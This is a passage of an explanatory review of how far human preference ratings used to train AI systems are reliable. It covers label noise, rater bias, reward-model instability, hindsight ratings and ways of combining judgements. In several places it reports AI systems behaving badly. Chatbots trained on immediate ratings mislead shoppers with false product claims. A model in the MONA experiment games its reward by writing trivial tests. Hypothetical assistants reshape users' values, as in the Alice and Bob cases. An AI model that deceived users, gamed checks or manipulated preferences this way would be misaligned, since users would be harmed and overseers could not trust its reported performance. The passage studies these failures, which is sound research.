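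Wu also tested 15 language models as replacements for raters. When Wu falsely told them, without pressure, that they had chosen the other response, nine almost always objected while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. Removing that reasoning made four models accept the false choice significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the models to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

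### Training on reversed labels

In the third experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset at random and trained reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved with 16.3% of labels reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 32.6% reversed for one with 2 billion. Yet the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

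Most of this follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If a developer reverses a random share r of the labels, the share that favours A changes from q to q′, where

q′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2r) × (q − 0.5)

When r is 30%, a 60% majority shrinks to 54%. It remains a majority until r reaches 50%, so in an ideal fit the gaps between scores shrink but the ranking stays the same. A small gap halves when r is 25%, and a gap of 2.20 halves when r is about 19%. One of Wu's two thresholds is below both of these values of r, and the other is above both. Smaller gaps are a reasonable response to noisier labels, and a developer could restore them by multiplying the scores.

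In practice, with 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so these changes must have mostly cancelled out, with about 6% of pairs going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the original labels from different random starting points would probably also disagree on some pairs, so the reversals probably don't account for all of the 11%.

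To test the effect on a chatbot's answers, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the reward models to pick the best, and judged the picks with the model trained on the original labels. At 50% corruption, picking by score was no better than picking at random. The highest score still rose as more responses became available, so a developer who watched only the reward model's own scores would have seen steady improvement. But at 50% corruption the labels are random, and raters are unlikely to be that unreliable overall.

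The models trained on noisier labels also relied more on length. The ordinary correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed, then fell back to 0.15 at 50%. Wu's main text reports a rise to 0.39 at 50%, but that figure is a rank correlation.

Reversing the labels of close pairs did more harm than reversing the same number of clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller model changed its ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the pairs with the largest gaps. This is surprising because a nearly even split between raters stays nearly even when their labels are reversed, so the formula predicts little harm. The result may depend on how Wu measured closeness. Wu argues that choice blindness is most likely in close pairs, but the evidence for this comes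 from the language models, not the 50 workers.

The 91% from the human experiment therefore does not estimate how many labels are wrong. In the training experiment, a computer reversed the labels regardless of what raters thought. Random reversals shrink every score gap towards zero, while a change in the mix of perspectives can make the other option score higher. Test labels from the same mix of raters would not reveal that change, because a reward model trained on the 20/80 mix would correctly predict that most of them favour the remote trial.

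### Raters under strain

A rater's own state might also shift her judgements. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters who work for long periods with distressing material come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. Raters who work under the same conditions would share this shift, so averaging their judgements would not remove it.

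Their model is a version of the mixture above. If a share f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by δ, the proportion of all labels favouring that response rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split 50/50 splits 53/47 in favour of the comforting response, and the score gap rises by 0.12.

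A small change in the reward gap between two responses can matter during reinforcement learning. In the ideal solution, a change of Δr in the gap multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, a change of 0.12 makes the odds about 3.3 times as high. The same calculation applies when a shift in perspective changes the gap.

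Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also separate bias from imprecision. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the 3-point shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for testing them. They have not yet measured raters' states or any effect on labels. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Testing their most direct prediction, that raters prefer more comforting responses as their exposure increases, requires records that AI companies keep private.

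A planned pilot would score the responses of three versions of one openly available model to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others purely factual. The pilot would test whether the measures of comforting language work. It could not show that strained raters caused any pattern in the responses, partly because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the comparisons used to train the model.

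They treat the effect of strain as a distortion, but a supporter of the experience view could disagree. A distressed rater may know better than a calm one what a distressed user wants to hear, but she may also overvalue immediate relief. To weigh these possibilities, researchers would need to find out how users felt later.

### Instability that raters did not cause

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so it cannot be unreliable in the way a rater can. Its ranking can still change when someone rewords the responses without changing their meaning. To find out whether it inherited this from raters, researchers would have to show both versions to raters as well:

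| Raters' ranking after rewording | Reward model's ranking after rewording | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays the same | Changes | The reward model's own instability |
| Changes | Changes in the same direction | Possibly inherited from raters |
| Changes | Stays the same | The reward model did not pick up the raters' shift |

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for such changes in four reward models. The researchers began with pairs that a model ranked correctly, found the words that most affected its scores, and had GPT-4o replace them with similar words until the ranking reversed. They also added phrases, such as a warning that the better response might be misleading. The reversals show that the weakness exists, but not how often ordinary rewording triggers it. The added phrases are also a doubtful test, since a rater might reasonably mark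 down an answer that warns against trusting it.

Even rare reversals can matter, because a chatbot in training can learn to exploit a phrase that the reward model scores too highly. The researchers tried to correct the scores with a second network that picked out the features making them unstable. On harmlessness data, their best general method restored the right ranking for 81% to 100% of pairs with added phrases, but for only 21% to 65% of paraphrased pairs.

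Some of a reward model's preferences may come from the language model it started as. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten open reward models to score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The one built on Google's Gemma put "love" near the top, while the one built on Meta's Llama put "freedom" first. Across the ten models, the choice of starting model helped to explain differences in the rankings, but how close the models were in rank on a standard benchmark explained much more.

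Many of the models also gave higher scores to more common words, which could be another effect of their original training on text. When the researchers allowed for how positive each word was, most of this disappeared for the question about the best thing ever, but it remained in eight of the ten models for the question about the worst thing ever.

Besides reversing the rankings, changing "best" to "worst" also affected which words the models separated most finely. Nine of the ten models separated positive words more finely than negative ones when the question asked for the best thing, and five did the opposite when it asked for the worst. Christian and colleagues compare this with human framing effects, in which people pay more attention to good features when choosing an option and to bad features when rejecting one. They suggest that asking raters only which response is better may leave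 reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses. The models would then have inherited the effect from their raters, but the researchers did not test this by training models on both kinds of question.

### Testing whether a perspective carries over

None of these experiments trained separate reward models on labels from raters assigned to different perspectives. The claim that reward models inherit shifts in perspective therefore rests on the mixture calculation and on related cases. The closest case is the test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which one model learned from both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The raters used different criteria, but nobody told them whose life to consider or from what point in time.

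A direct test would randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs either for the user or for her father. Researchers could then train two reward models for each perspective, using different raters' labels for each model. If models from different perspectives disagreed on 20% of new pairs and models from the same perspective disagreed on 12%, the extra 8 points would be evidence that the models had inherited the effect of perspective from the raters. Without the same-perspective comparison, researchers could mistake ordinary differences between training runs for that effect.

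If perspectives do carry over, a developer could add the intended one to each prompt and train a single reward model to give different scores for the user and her father. The model would have to respond to a change of a few words. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of similar questions that needed different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, gave the right answer the higher score only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, were right 83% of the time. Newer reward models may do better, but a developer would need to check that changing "for the user" to "for her father" changes the scores.

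## Whether showing raters the outcome makes their judgements reliable

Raters usually compare AI responses before anyone knows how the advice will turn out, so they give foresight ratings. Supporters of the experience view prefer hindsight ratings from people who have lived through the outcome, or have at least seen it or a simulation of it. Researchers have begun to collect such ratings for AI advice, and the results are promising for simple outcomes that arrive quickly.

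### How a response can influence its own rating

To judge the job advice in advance, a rater has to predict what will happen if the user follows it, and she gets much of her information from the response itself. Suppose the remote trial would be worth 80 points to the user if the employer agreed and 30 if he refused, and that such employers agree 40% of the time. The advice to ask for the trial is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 points, which is less than the 55 for taking the job. But if the response claims that employers nearly always agree, and the rater therefore believes the chance is 90%, she will value the advice at 75 points and prefer it to taking the job.

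In general,

value the rater expects = true value + her error

Training a chatbot to earn higher ratings can improve its advice or make raters more optimistic about the results. A confident claim about employers may be easier to produce than better advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that RLHF therefore rewards responses that make people too optimistic. Adding raters would not solve this, because they would all read the same claim.

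### What raters expect to happen next

A rating of unfinished behaviour also depends on what the rater expects to happen next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but one that makes mistakes may go over the edge. Two raters who care equally about speed and safety can prefer different roads if they disagree about how well the car will drive.

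The regret rule in the vehicle game assumed the best possible play after each path. Dandekar and colleagues replace this with whatever play the rater expects. Suppose a safe move is worth 0, while a risky move leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, depending on what the AI system does next. A rater who expects the system to win 80% of the time values the risky move at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and prefers it. If the system wins only 40% of the time, the risky move is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and her preference has taught the system the wrong choice.

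They also prove a limit on the harm from misjudgements in a simplified setting, where raters compare single moves and always choose the one they judge better. If a rater misjudges a move's value by δ, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the trained system's expected total score falls by at most δ/(1 − γ). With δ at 3 points and γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 30 points.

In one simulation, an agent learned to cross a grid with cliffs from computer-generated labels based on different assumptions about its skill. When half of the agent's moves were random, labels that accounted for this gave an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels based on no random moves. But when 10% of moves were random, the agent did better with labels based on perfect control (3.1) than with labels based on the correct rate (1.5).

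Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's beliefs affect their labels. They randomly assigned 259 people to watch a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove legally in both clips, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Excluding people who failed quality checks and balancing the groups left 46 people in each group.

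People who had seen a video of the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen a video of good driving (p = 0.015). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would have given the more cautious answers about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

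A rater who has just seen a car crash has good reason to want that car to drive slowly, but a developer who sees only the rater's label cannot tell whether the rater dislikes speed or distrusts the car.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, similarly argue that a rater judging unfinished reasoning may prefer or reject a step depending on whether she imagines it leading to a good or bad answer. They tested a training method based on this idea, but not whether raters reverse their preferences in this way. The job advice is unfinished in the same sense. One rater may imagine the user preparing a careful proposal for remote work, while another may imagine her sending a two-line email on Thursday night.

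### Simulating the outcome

Liang and colleagues propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate a response. Their main experiments used a shopping assistant, and worked like this:

1. A shopper who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all their features, but the shopper cannot.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
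3. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, simulates what the shopper finds out afterwards, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator who knows the outcome compares two such episodes and chooses the better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices in the usual way.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out step 3. This step matters because the world model can work without access to the chatbot's claims. In the job example, it would simulate the employer agreeing 40% of the time, whatever the response promised.

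Hindsight simulation removes errors that the response causes, but the world model can still be wrong. If the model simulated the employer agreeing 70% of the time, the remote trial would seem worth 65 points, and evaluators would wrongly prefer it to the job. The chatbot could not make this error larger by promising more.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied the training labels instead of human raters. It played the shopper, the world model and the evaluator, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The researchers scored each purchase −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise by how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product, up to a maximum of 1. Buying nothing scored 0.

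A chatbot trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers' purchases scored −0.71 on average. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of shoppers bought something unsuitable. The same chatbot trained with hindsight received a lower rating, 0.41, but its shoppers' purchases scored 0.18. They still scored 0.12 when the researchers simulated the outcomes with the chatbot's own, much smaller model. A rough simulator was therefore good enough for this task, where the outcome was a single fact about a product.

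### When people learned what they had bought

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, 100 for each. Each person shopped for a product with a required feature, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

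| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Average purchase score | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ratings (RLHF) | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. The difference of 0.05 was well within the margin of error, so a company that relied on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. After the outcome, the difference was more than one point.

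Averaging more foresight ratings would not have corrected their error. When people saw the outcome, the RLHF chatbot's average rating fell by 1.09 and the standard deviation rose from 0.94 to 1.55. If the foresight ratings had contained only random error, the average should have stayed the same. One would expect a greater spread when some people discover that they bought the right product and others that they didn't.

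The other chatbot's ratings barely changed, and even the ratings people gave it before the outcome correlated with how good their purchases were. The RLHF chatbot's early ratings showed no significant correlation. So the same person's foresight rating can be valid when the adviser is honest and nearly worthless when the adviser has learned to please her.

This is strong evidence about misleading claims, but it comes from an easy case. The outcome arrived within minutes and depended on a fact that anyone could check. A program with access to the product list could have caught the false claims without simulating anything. The researchers also gave people their requirements, so nobody had to work out what they wanted. Nobody rated the same outcome twice, so the study shows that hindsight improved validity but doesn't show whether it made people's answers more repeatable.

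### What a simulated outcome leaves out

A simulated outcome of the job advice would be a description, such as "the employer agreed, and she drove home every second weekend". The rater would no longer have to predict these events but would still have to imagine how they felt to live through, as a healthy person does when rating a description of an illness.

Showing each rater a single outcome also makes their judgements depend on luck. Suppose that, in the same example, a successful remote trial is instead worth 100 points and a failed one still 30. With a 40% chance of success, asking for the trial is now worth 58 points on average, more than the 55 for taking the job. But if each rater sees one simulated outcome of each response, 60% of them will see the trial fail and choose the job. A reward model fitted to their choices will rank the job first, because the choices record which outcome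 was better but not by how much.

Showing each rater several simulated outcomes together would reduce this problem. Kim and colleagues argue that people already judge decisions partly by what else could have happened, so they may prefer a sound decision with a modest result to a reckless one that turned out well. Raters who see only one result have less information for making that kind of judgement.

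### Asking again two days later

Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors, but they are harder to collect. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension called BITE for collecting them. After a user talks with a chatbot about a topic such as shopping, travel or homework, the extension asks for a rating of the conversation. If an email, such as a booking confirmation, later arrives on the same topic and with similar wording, the extension shows the user the original conversation and asks whether they would change the rating.

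Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first.

| Quality rated | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | Above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | Above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

All five changes were unfavourable to the chatbots overall, but the statistical evidence is weak. Only the change in trust was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and it would not meet the 0.01 threshold that a simple correction for five tests requires. The p-value for clarity also seems too high for 29 lowered ratings and none raised. The researchers probably compared averages for each participant, which would limit the sample to at most eight people.

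Interviews gave some idea of why people changed their minds. One participant had followed a recipe from a chatbot, found parts of it confusing and got less food than she expected. Another had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. A third raised his ratings after reading research papers on the subject. Supporters of hindsight hope for corrections like these, although BITE did not record the recipe conversation.

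Something other than the outcome may have changed the ratings. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that an email about a trip does not show that the user followed the chatbot's advice. One participant said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how much the chatbot flattered her, so the questions may have lowered some ratings. A comparison group that rated the same conversations again after two days, without any related event, would show how much of the change came from the outcome. About 69% of the recorded conversations concerned homework, and few concerned careers or relationships, so the study provides little evidence about cases like the job advice.

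### Liking a chatbot now and doing well later

Larger studies have followed people for longer, but they measured people's welfare instead of asking them to rate the responses again. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides the clearest comparison. In a randomised trial, people talked for a month to versions of an AI system that either sought or avoided a personal relationship with them. The relationship-seeking versions made people feel better in the moment, by about 2.5 percentage points, though this benefit shrank with repeated sessions. After a month, they had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a benefit larger than that is unlikely.

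Advice can follow the same pattern. *Tailored to you* describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants' well-being did not improve.

Some AI behaviour may make people worse off. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI system, or to none. Those with an AI system discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The main finding, stated in the title, is an effect on people's relationships with other humans, which a rater comparing two responses would never see.

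*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the study links to less contact with other people. But the researchers did not assign people to use the service, so people whose lives were getting worse may have kept using it for that reason. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and those who dropped out may have fared differently.

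Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call the reliance on immediate satisfaction "alignment myopia" and want developers to train for longer-term well-being. Anderson and colleagues propose more specifically that AI companies offer an optional mode that they train and test on delayed outcomes, such as how much users regret their decisions and whether they make progress towards their goals. To avoid paternalism, this mode would let users choose whether the assistant should simply help or also challenge them, and let them overrule it.

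Anderson and colleagues admit that such outcomes are difficult to train on. If the user is unhappy a year after taking the job, nobody can easily tell which of her many conversations with the assistant contributed, or whether any did. Most users will never report back. Even with better records, there would still be the problem that whether the user regrets her decision depends on what she has come to value.

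### Being glad afterwards

People sometimes justify a decision by predicting that they will be glad they made it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined this reasoning in a 2009 article, using cases such as a teenager who decides to have a baby instead of waiting until she is older. She will love her child and be sincerely glad she had it. This does not show that she decided well, because if she had waited, she would probably have loved a different child and been just as glad. Her later judgement is reasonable, but it comes from an attachment that the decision created.

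The same thing could happen with the job. Suppose 80% of users who take it are glad a year later, and so are 80% of those who try remote work. If people in each group have become attached to the life they have, we can't tell from their hindsight ratings which advice was better.

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has adjusted it to fit her circumstances. Jon Elster's example is the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Other kinds of adaptation actually improve a person's life. A user who has moved may now have good friends in the city, or she may have stopped expecting to see her father more than twice a year. Either change would raise her hindsight rating of the move.

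An AI system could also cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the original request would have been horrified.

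Their second example shows how training can favour this kind of influence. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he does not initially want to see. This scores −100 by his original values, but seeing the theories changes his values so that he scores it at +100 from then on. If the developer scores each step by what Bob values at the time, three steps earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, compared with −300 by his original values. If Bob rated the outcome in hindsight, he would be using his changed values.

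Always using people's original values also has a drawback. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns and could prevent him from outgrowing them, a problem they call "reward lock-in".

They compared eight ways of choosing which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations. They also pointed out that the mathematics cannot distinguish good influence from bad. If Bob's story were about a good teacher instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be the same.

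Hindsight ratings can still be useful. A shopper who discovers that her television lacks 8K resolution learns a fact, but her values stay the same, so her second rating is better informed than her first. The objection that an outcome can change the rater's values becomes stronger as the outcome takes longer and changes the person more. Foresight is also least reliable in those cases.

### Outcomes that nobody can report on

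No rater will live to report on an outcome three centuries away. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach the correct answer as raters see further ahead, but the proof assumes that later years count for less. If each year counts γ times as much as the one before, a rater who sees N years ahead could misjudge the difference between two options by up to γ^(N + 1) times the largest possible difference. If each year counts 4% less than the one before, a rater who sees 30 years ahead could be off by up to 28% of that maximum. If each year counts only 0.1% less, the possible error is 97%, so the proof guarantees almost nothing for someone who cares about distant generations almost as much as her own.

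A developer could simulate the far future instead. Researchers could correct a simulator for the job advice by comparing simulated years with real ones, but they have no record of a world centuries away, so raters would be judging the simulator's assumptions. Raters would also still be judging by present-day values.

### Approval in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that in some cases an AI system's training should deliberately ignore how its actions turned out. They are concerned about systems that learn plans of several steps which earn high rewards without being what anyone wanted. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it trains a system to choose the action with the highest value of

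reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), replaces the second part with a human or AI overseer's judgement of the action:

reward now + approval for how useful the action should be later

The overseer can consult forecasts, prediction markets or whole research projects, but must not use the observed consequences of the action.

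Suppose an assistant will talk to a user for a year and receive its rating at the end. On Friday, it could persuade her that people who often visit their parents never succeed. An overseer who read this would take off 2 points, but a year later the user would feel better about having moved, which would add 5 points to the final rating. Ordinary training would therefore reinforce the persuasion, for a net reward of 3 points. Under MONA, the persuasion would receive only the −2, so training would not reinforce it.

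In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write valid but trivial tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better code. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the problem could return if the approval depended on outcomes, which is a direct argument against training on real hindsight ratings.

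One drawback of MONA is that a system trained with it will not learn a good strategy that its overseers fail to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, an AI system that plays the board game Go. Top players thought the move was a blunder until the game was over, so an overseer judging it in advance would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025, because they thought the dangers of incomprehensible strategies were still limited.

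The method also does not prevent a system from misleading the overseer within a single response. Farquhar and colleagues say it cannot solve sycophancy, because the system can still gain approval by making the overseer expect a good result. A false claim that employers nearly always agree to remote work would receive as much reward under MONA as under ordinary RLHF.

Hindsight simulation addresses that kind of false promise, and it may be compatible with MONA. A simulated outcome is a forecast rather than an observation of the AI system's effects on the world, so an overseer could consult one without clearly breaking MONA's rule. The developer would have to decide whether the overseer judges the simulated year by the user's present values or by the values she develops in the simulation. Using her later values would again reward persuasion, while using her present ones would risk locking them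 in.

Developers could also collect real hindsight ratings from a sample of users and use them to check their overseers and simulators, but not to reward the assistant. If overseers had usually approved the remote trial but most users' employers had refused it, the developer would know that the approvals were too optimistic. Each correction would let some information about outcomes back into training, so the developer would have to watch for users whose values the assistant had changed. This check is impossible for outcomes beyond a human lifetime, for which the only available human judgement is approval in advance.

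## How combining judgements from several perspectives can fail

Even after seeing how a year turned out, raters can disagree about which advice was better, because one is thinking of the user and another of the user's father. A developer could choose one perspective on moral grounds, or could try to combine judgements from several into one ranking or score, which is called aggregation. Economists and philosophers have studied aggregation mainly for groups of voters, but the same problems arise when one rater judges from several perspectives.

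### Three perspectives on three responses

Suppose raters compare three responses. Response A advises taking the job, B advises asking for a remote trial, and C advises turning the job down. The rankings depend on the perspective:

| Perspective | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The user's career, seen from outside | A | B | C |
| 2. The user's daily life, seen from inside | B | C | A |
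| 3. The father's year | C | A | B |

The father would most like his daughter to stay, but he would rather she moved for good than spent six months deciding.

If a third of the raters take each perspective, two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though every rater is consistent. Whichever response the developer picks, two-thirds of the raters prefer a specific alternative.

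A reward model trained on these comparisons would follow the Borda count, which here gives a response 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. With equal shares, all three responses average 1 point. With other shares, one of them wins:

| Raters taking perspectives 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-third each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
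| 40%, 35%, 25% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.85 | B |
| 45%, 30%, 25% | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.80 | A |

In the second row, B wins although 65% of the raters prefer A to B. A's lead over B equals 1 minus three times the share of raters who take perspective 2, so B overtakes A when that share exceeds a third. Moving 5% of the raters from one perspective to another changes the winner, even though a clear majority prefers A to B in both rows.

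The result also depends on C, which wins in neither row. If the developer dropped C from the second row, A would beat B by 65% to 35%.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that every method of combining rankings has some fault of this kind. If there are at least three options, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and always returns a complete ranking without cycles.
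- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking (the weak Pareto condition).
- The combined ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single person's ranking always prevails (no dictator).

Much of the trouble comes from independence, which requires the method to rank any two of the options A, B and C without using judgements about the third. The three resulting decisions may not form a consistent ranking. Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence but can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Borda count avoids cycles by giving up independence. A developer who chooses one perspective to decide every comparison makes that perspective a dictator in Arrow's sense.

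In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) doubts that independence is worth keeping. Someone who ranks three options between A and B probably cares more about the difference between A and B than someone who ranks A and B next to each other, and the Borda count uses this information. But the gap in the ranking is only a rough guide to how much she cares, because a person may rank five careers while caring very little which one she gets.

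Pettigrew would rather use the strength of each preference directly. Suppose three people score option A at 10, 4 and 7, and option B at 1, 5 and 3. The averages are 7 for A and 3 for B. If the scores are instead 5, 1 and 6 for A and 4, 10 and 4 for B, the averages are 4 and 6. Each person still prefers the same option as before, so a method that uses only rankings must give the same result in both cases.

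### Agreement for opposite reasons

People can agree on an option because their disagreements about other matters lead them to the same choice. This is a problem for the weak Pareto condition, which looks like the safest of the four because it applies only when everyone agrees.

Suppose two raters are judging the advice to take the job, and both care only about whether the move will make the user more independent of her father. The first rater thinks this is 90% likely and would be good, so she scores it +1 if it happens and −1 if it doesn't. The second thinks it is 10% likely and would be bad, so he scores it −1 if it happens and +1 if it doesn't. Their expected scores are

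first rater: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

second rater: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8

The two scores average 0.8. But if the developer averages the raters' beliefs and values separately, the probability is 50% and both results have a value of 0, so the job scores 0. If both raters score turning the job down at 0.5, they both prefer the job, but turning it down scores higher under the separate averages.

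There is a good argument for 0. However the year turns out, one rater will score it +1 and the other −1, so the average will be 0. The figure of 0.8 arises only because each rater is confident of getting the result that he or she wants. In general,

average of the scores = score from the averaged beliefs and values + covariance of beliefs and values

where the last term adds up, over the possible results, how far the raters who think a result more likely also value it more. In this example, that term accounts for the whole 0.8.

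Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life, which they would welcome. Others want to keep their traditions and expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge, because their reasons conflict. He does not think it is a reason against the bridge either, so he might not accept the score of 0.

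Cases where two people agree for opposite reasons are common in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. If the two assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree in this way. Preference data records only that both raters chose the same response, not why they chose it.

Pettigrew concludes that one should combine people's reasons before combining their preferences. In one of his examples, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and rescuers can block one shaft to keep it from flooding. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Kai is certain the miners are in shaft A, and Leo is certain they are in shaft B. If their beliefs get equal weight, blocking either shaft saves five miners on average, so blocking neither is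 better. But with equal numbers of raters like Kai and Leo, every pairwise comparison would split 50/50, and a reward model would give all three options the same score.

Combining beliefs and values separately can also fail, because the result can depend on how finely someone describes the possibilities. Pettigrew describes Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Maura would enjoy a biography of the president (+3) but hate a political drama (−5), and Noni's values are the reverse. Each is 75% confident that it is the film she would enjoy, so each values going at 1 and staying at home at 0. If they describe the option only as "see *Washington*", its combined value is 1 and they should go. If they distinguish the two kinds of film, the combined value of each is −1 and they should stay at home.

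A narrower rule would respect agreement only when people share both beliefs and values, but Mongin shows that shared beliefs can also mislead. Suppose 5% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, because the other person's ball is probably black. An observer who hears both can work out that they drew two white balls, so the total is even. Similarly, two raters might each know one fact that slightly favours the remote trial, even though the two facts together would rule it out, so the developer would need to collect the facts raters know as well as their choices.

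### Combining patient and impatient judgements

Another failure occurs when perspectives differ in how much weight they give to the future. Suppose a patient rater counts each year 90% as much as the one before, and an impatient rater counts it 50% as much. The table shows how they value two choices, and the average of their values:

| Choice | Patient rater | Impatient rater | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
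| 10 points now or 14 in one year | 10 or 12.6 | 10 or 7 | 10 or 9.8 |
| 10 points in one year or 14 in two | 9 or 11.34 | 5 or 3.5 | 7 or 7.42 |

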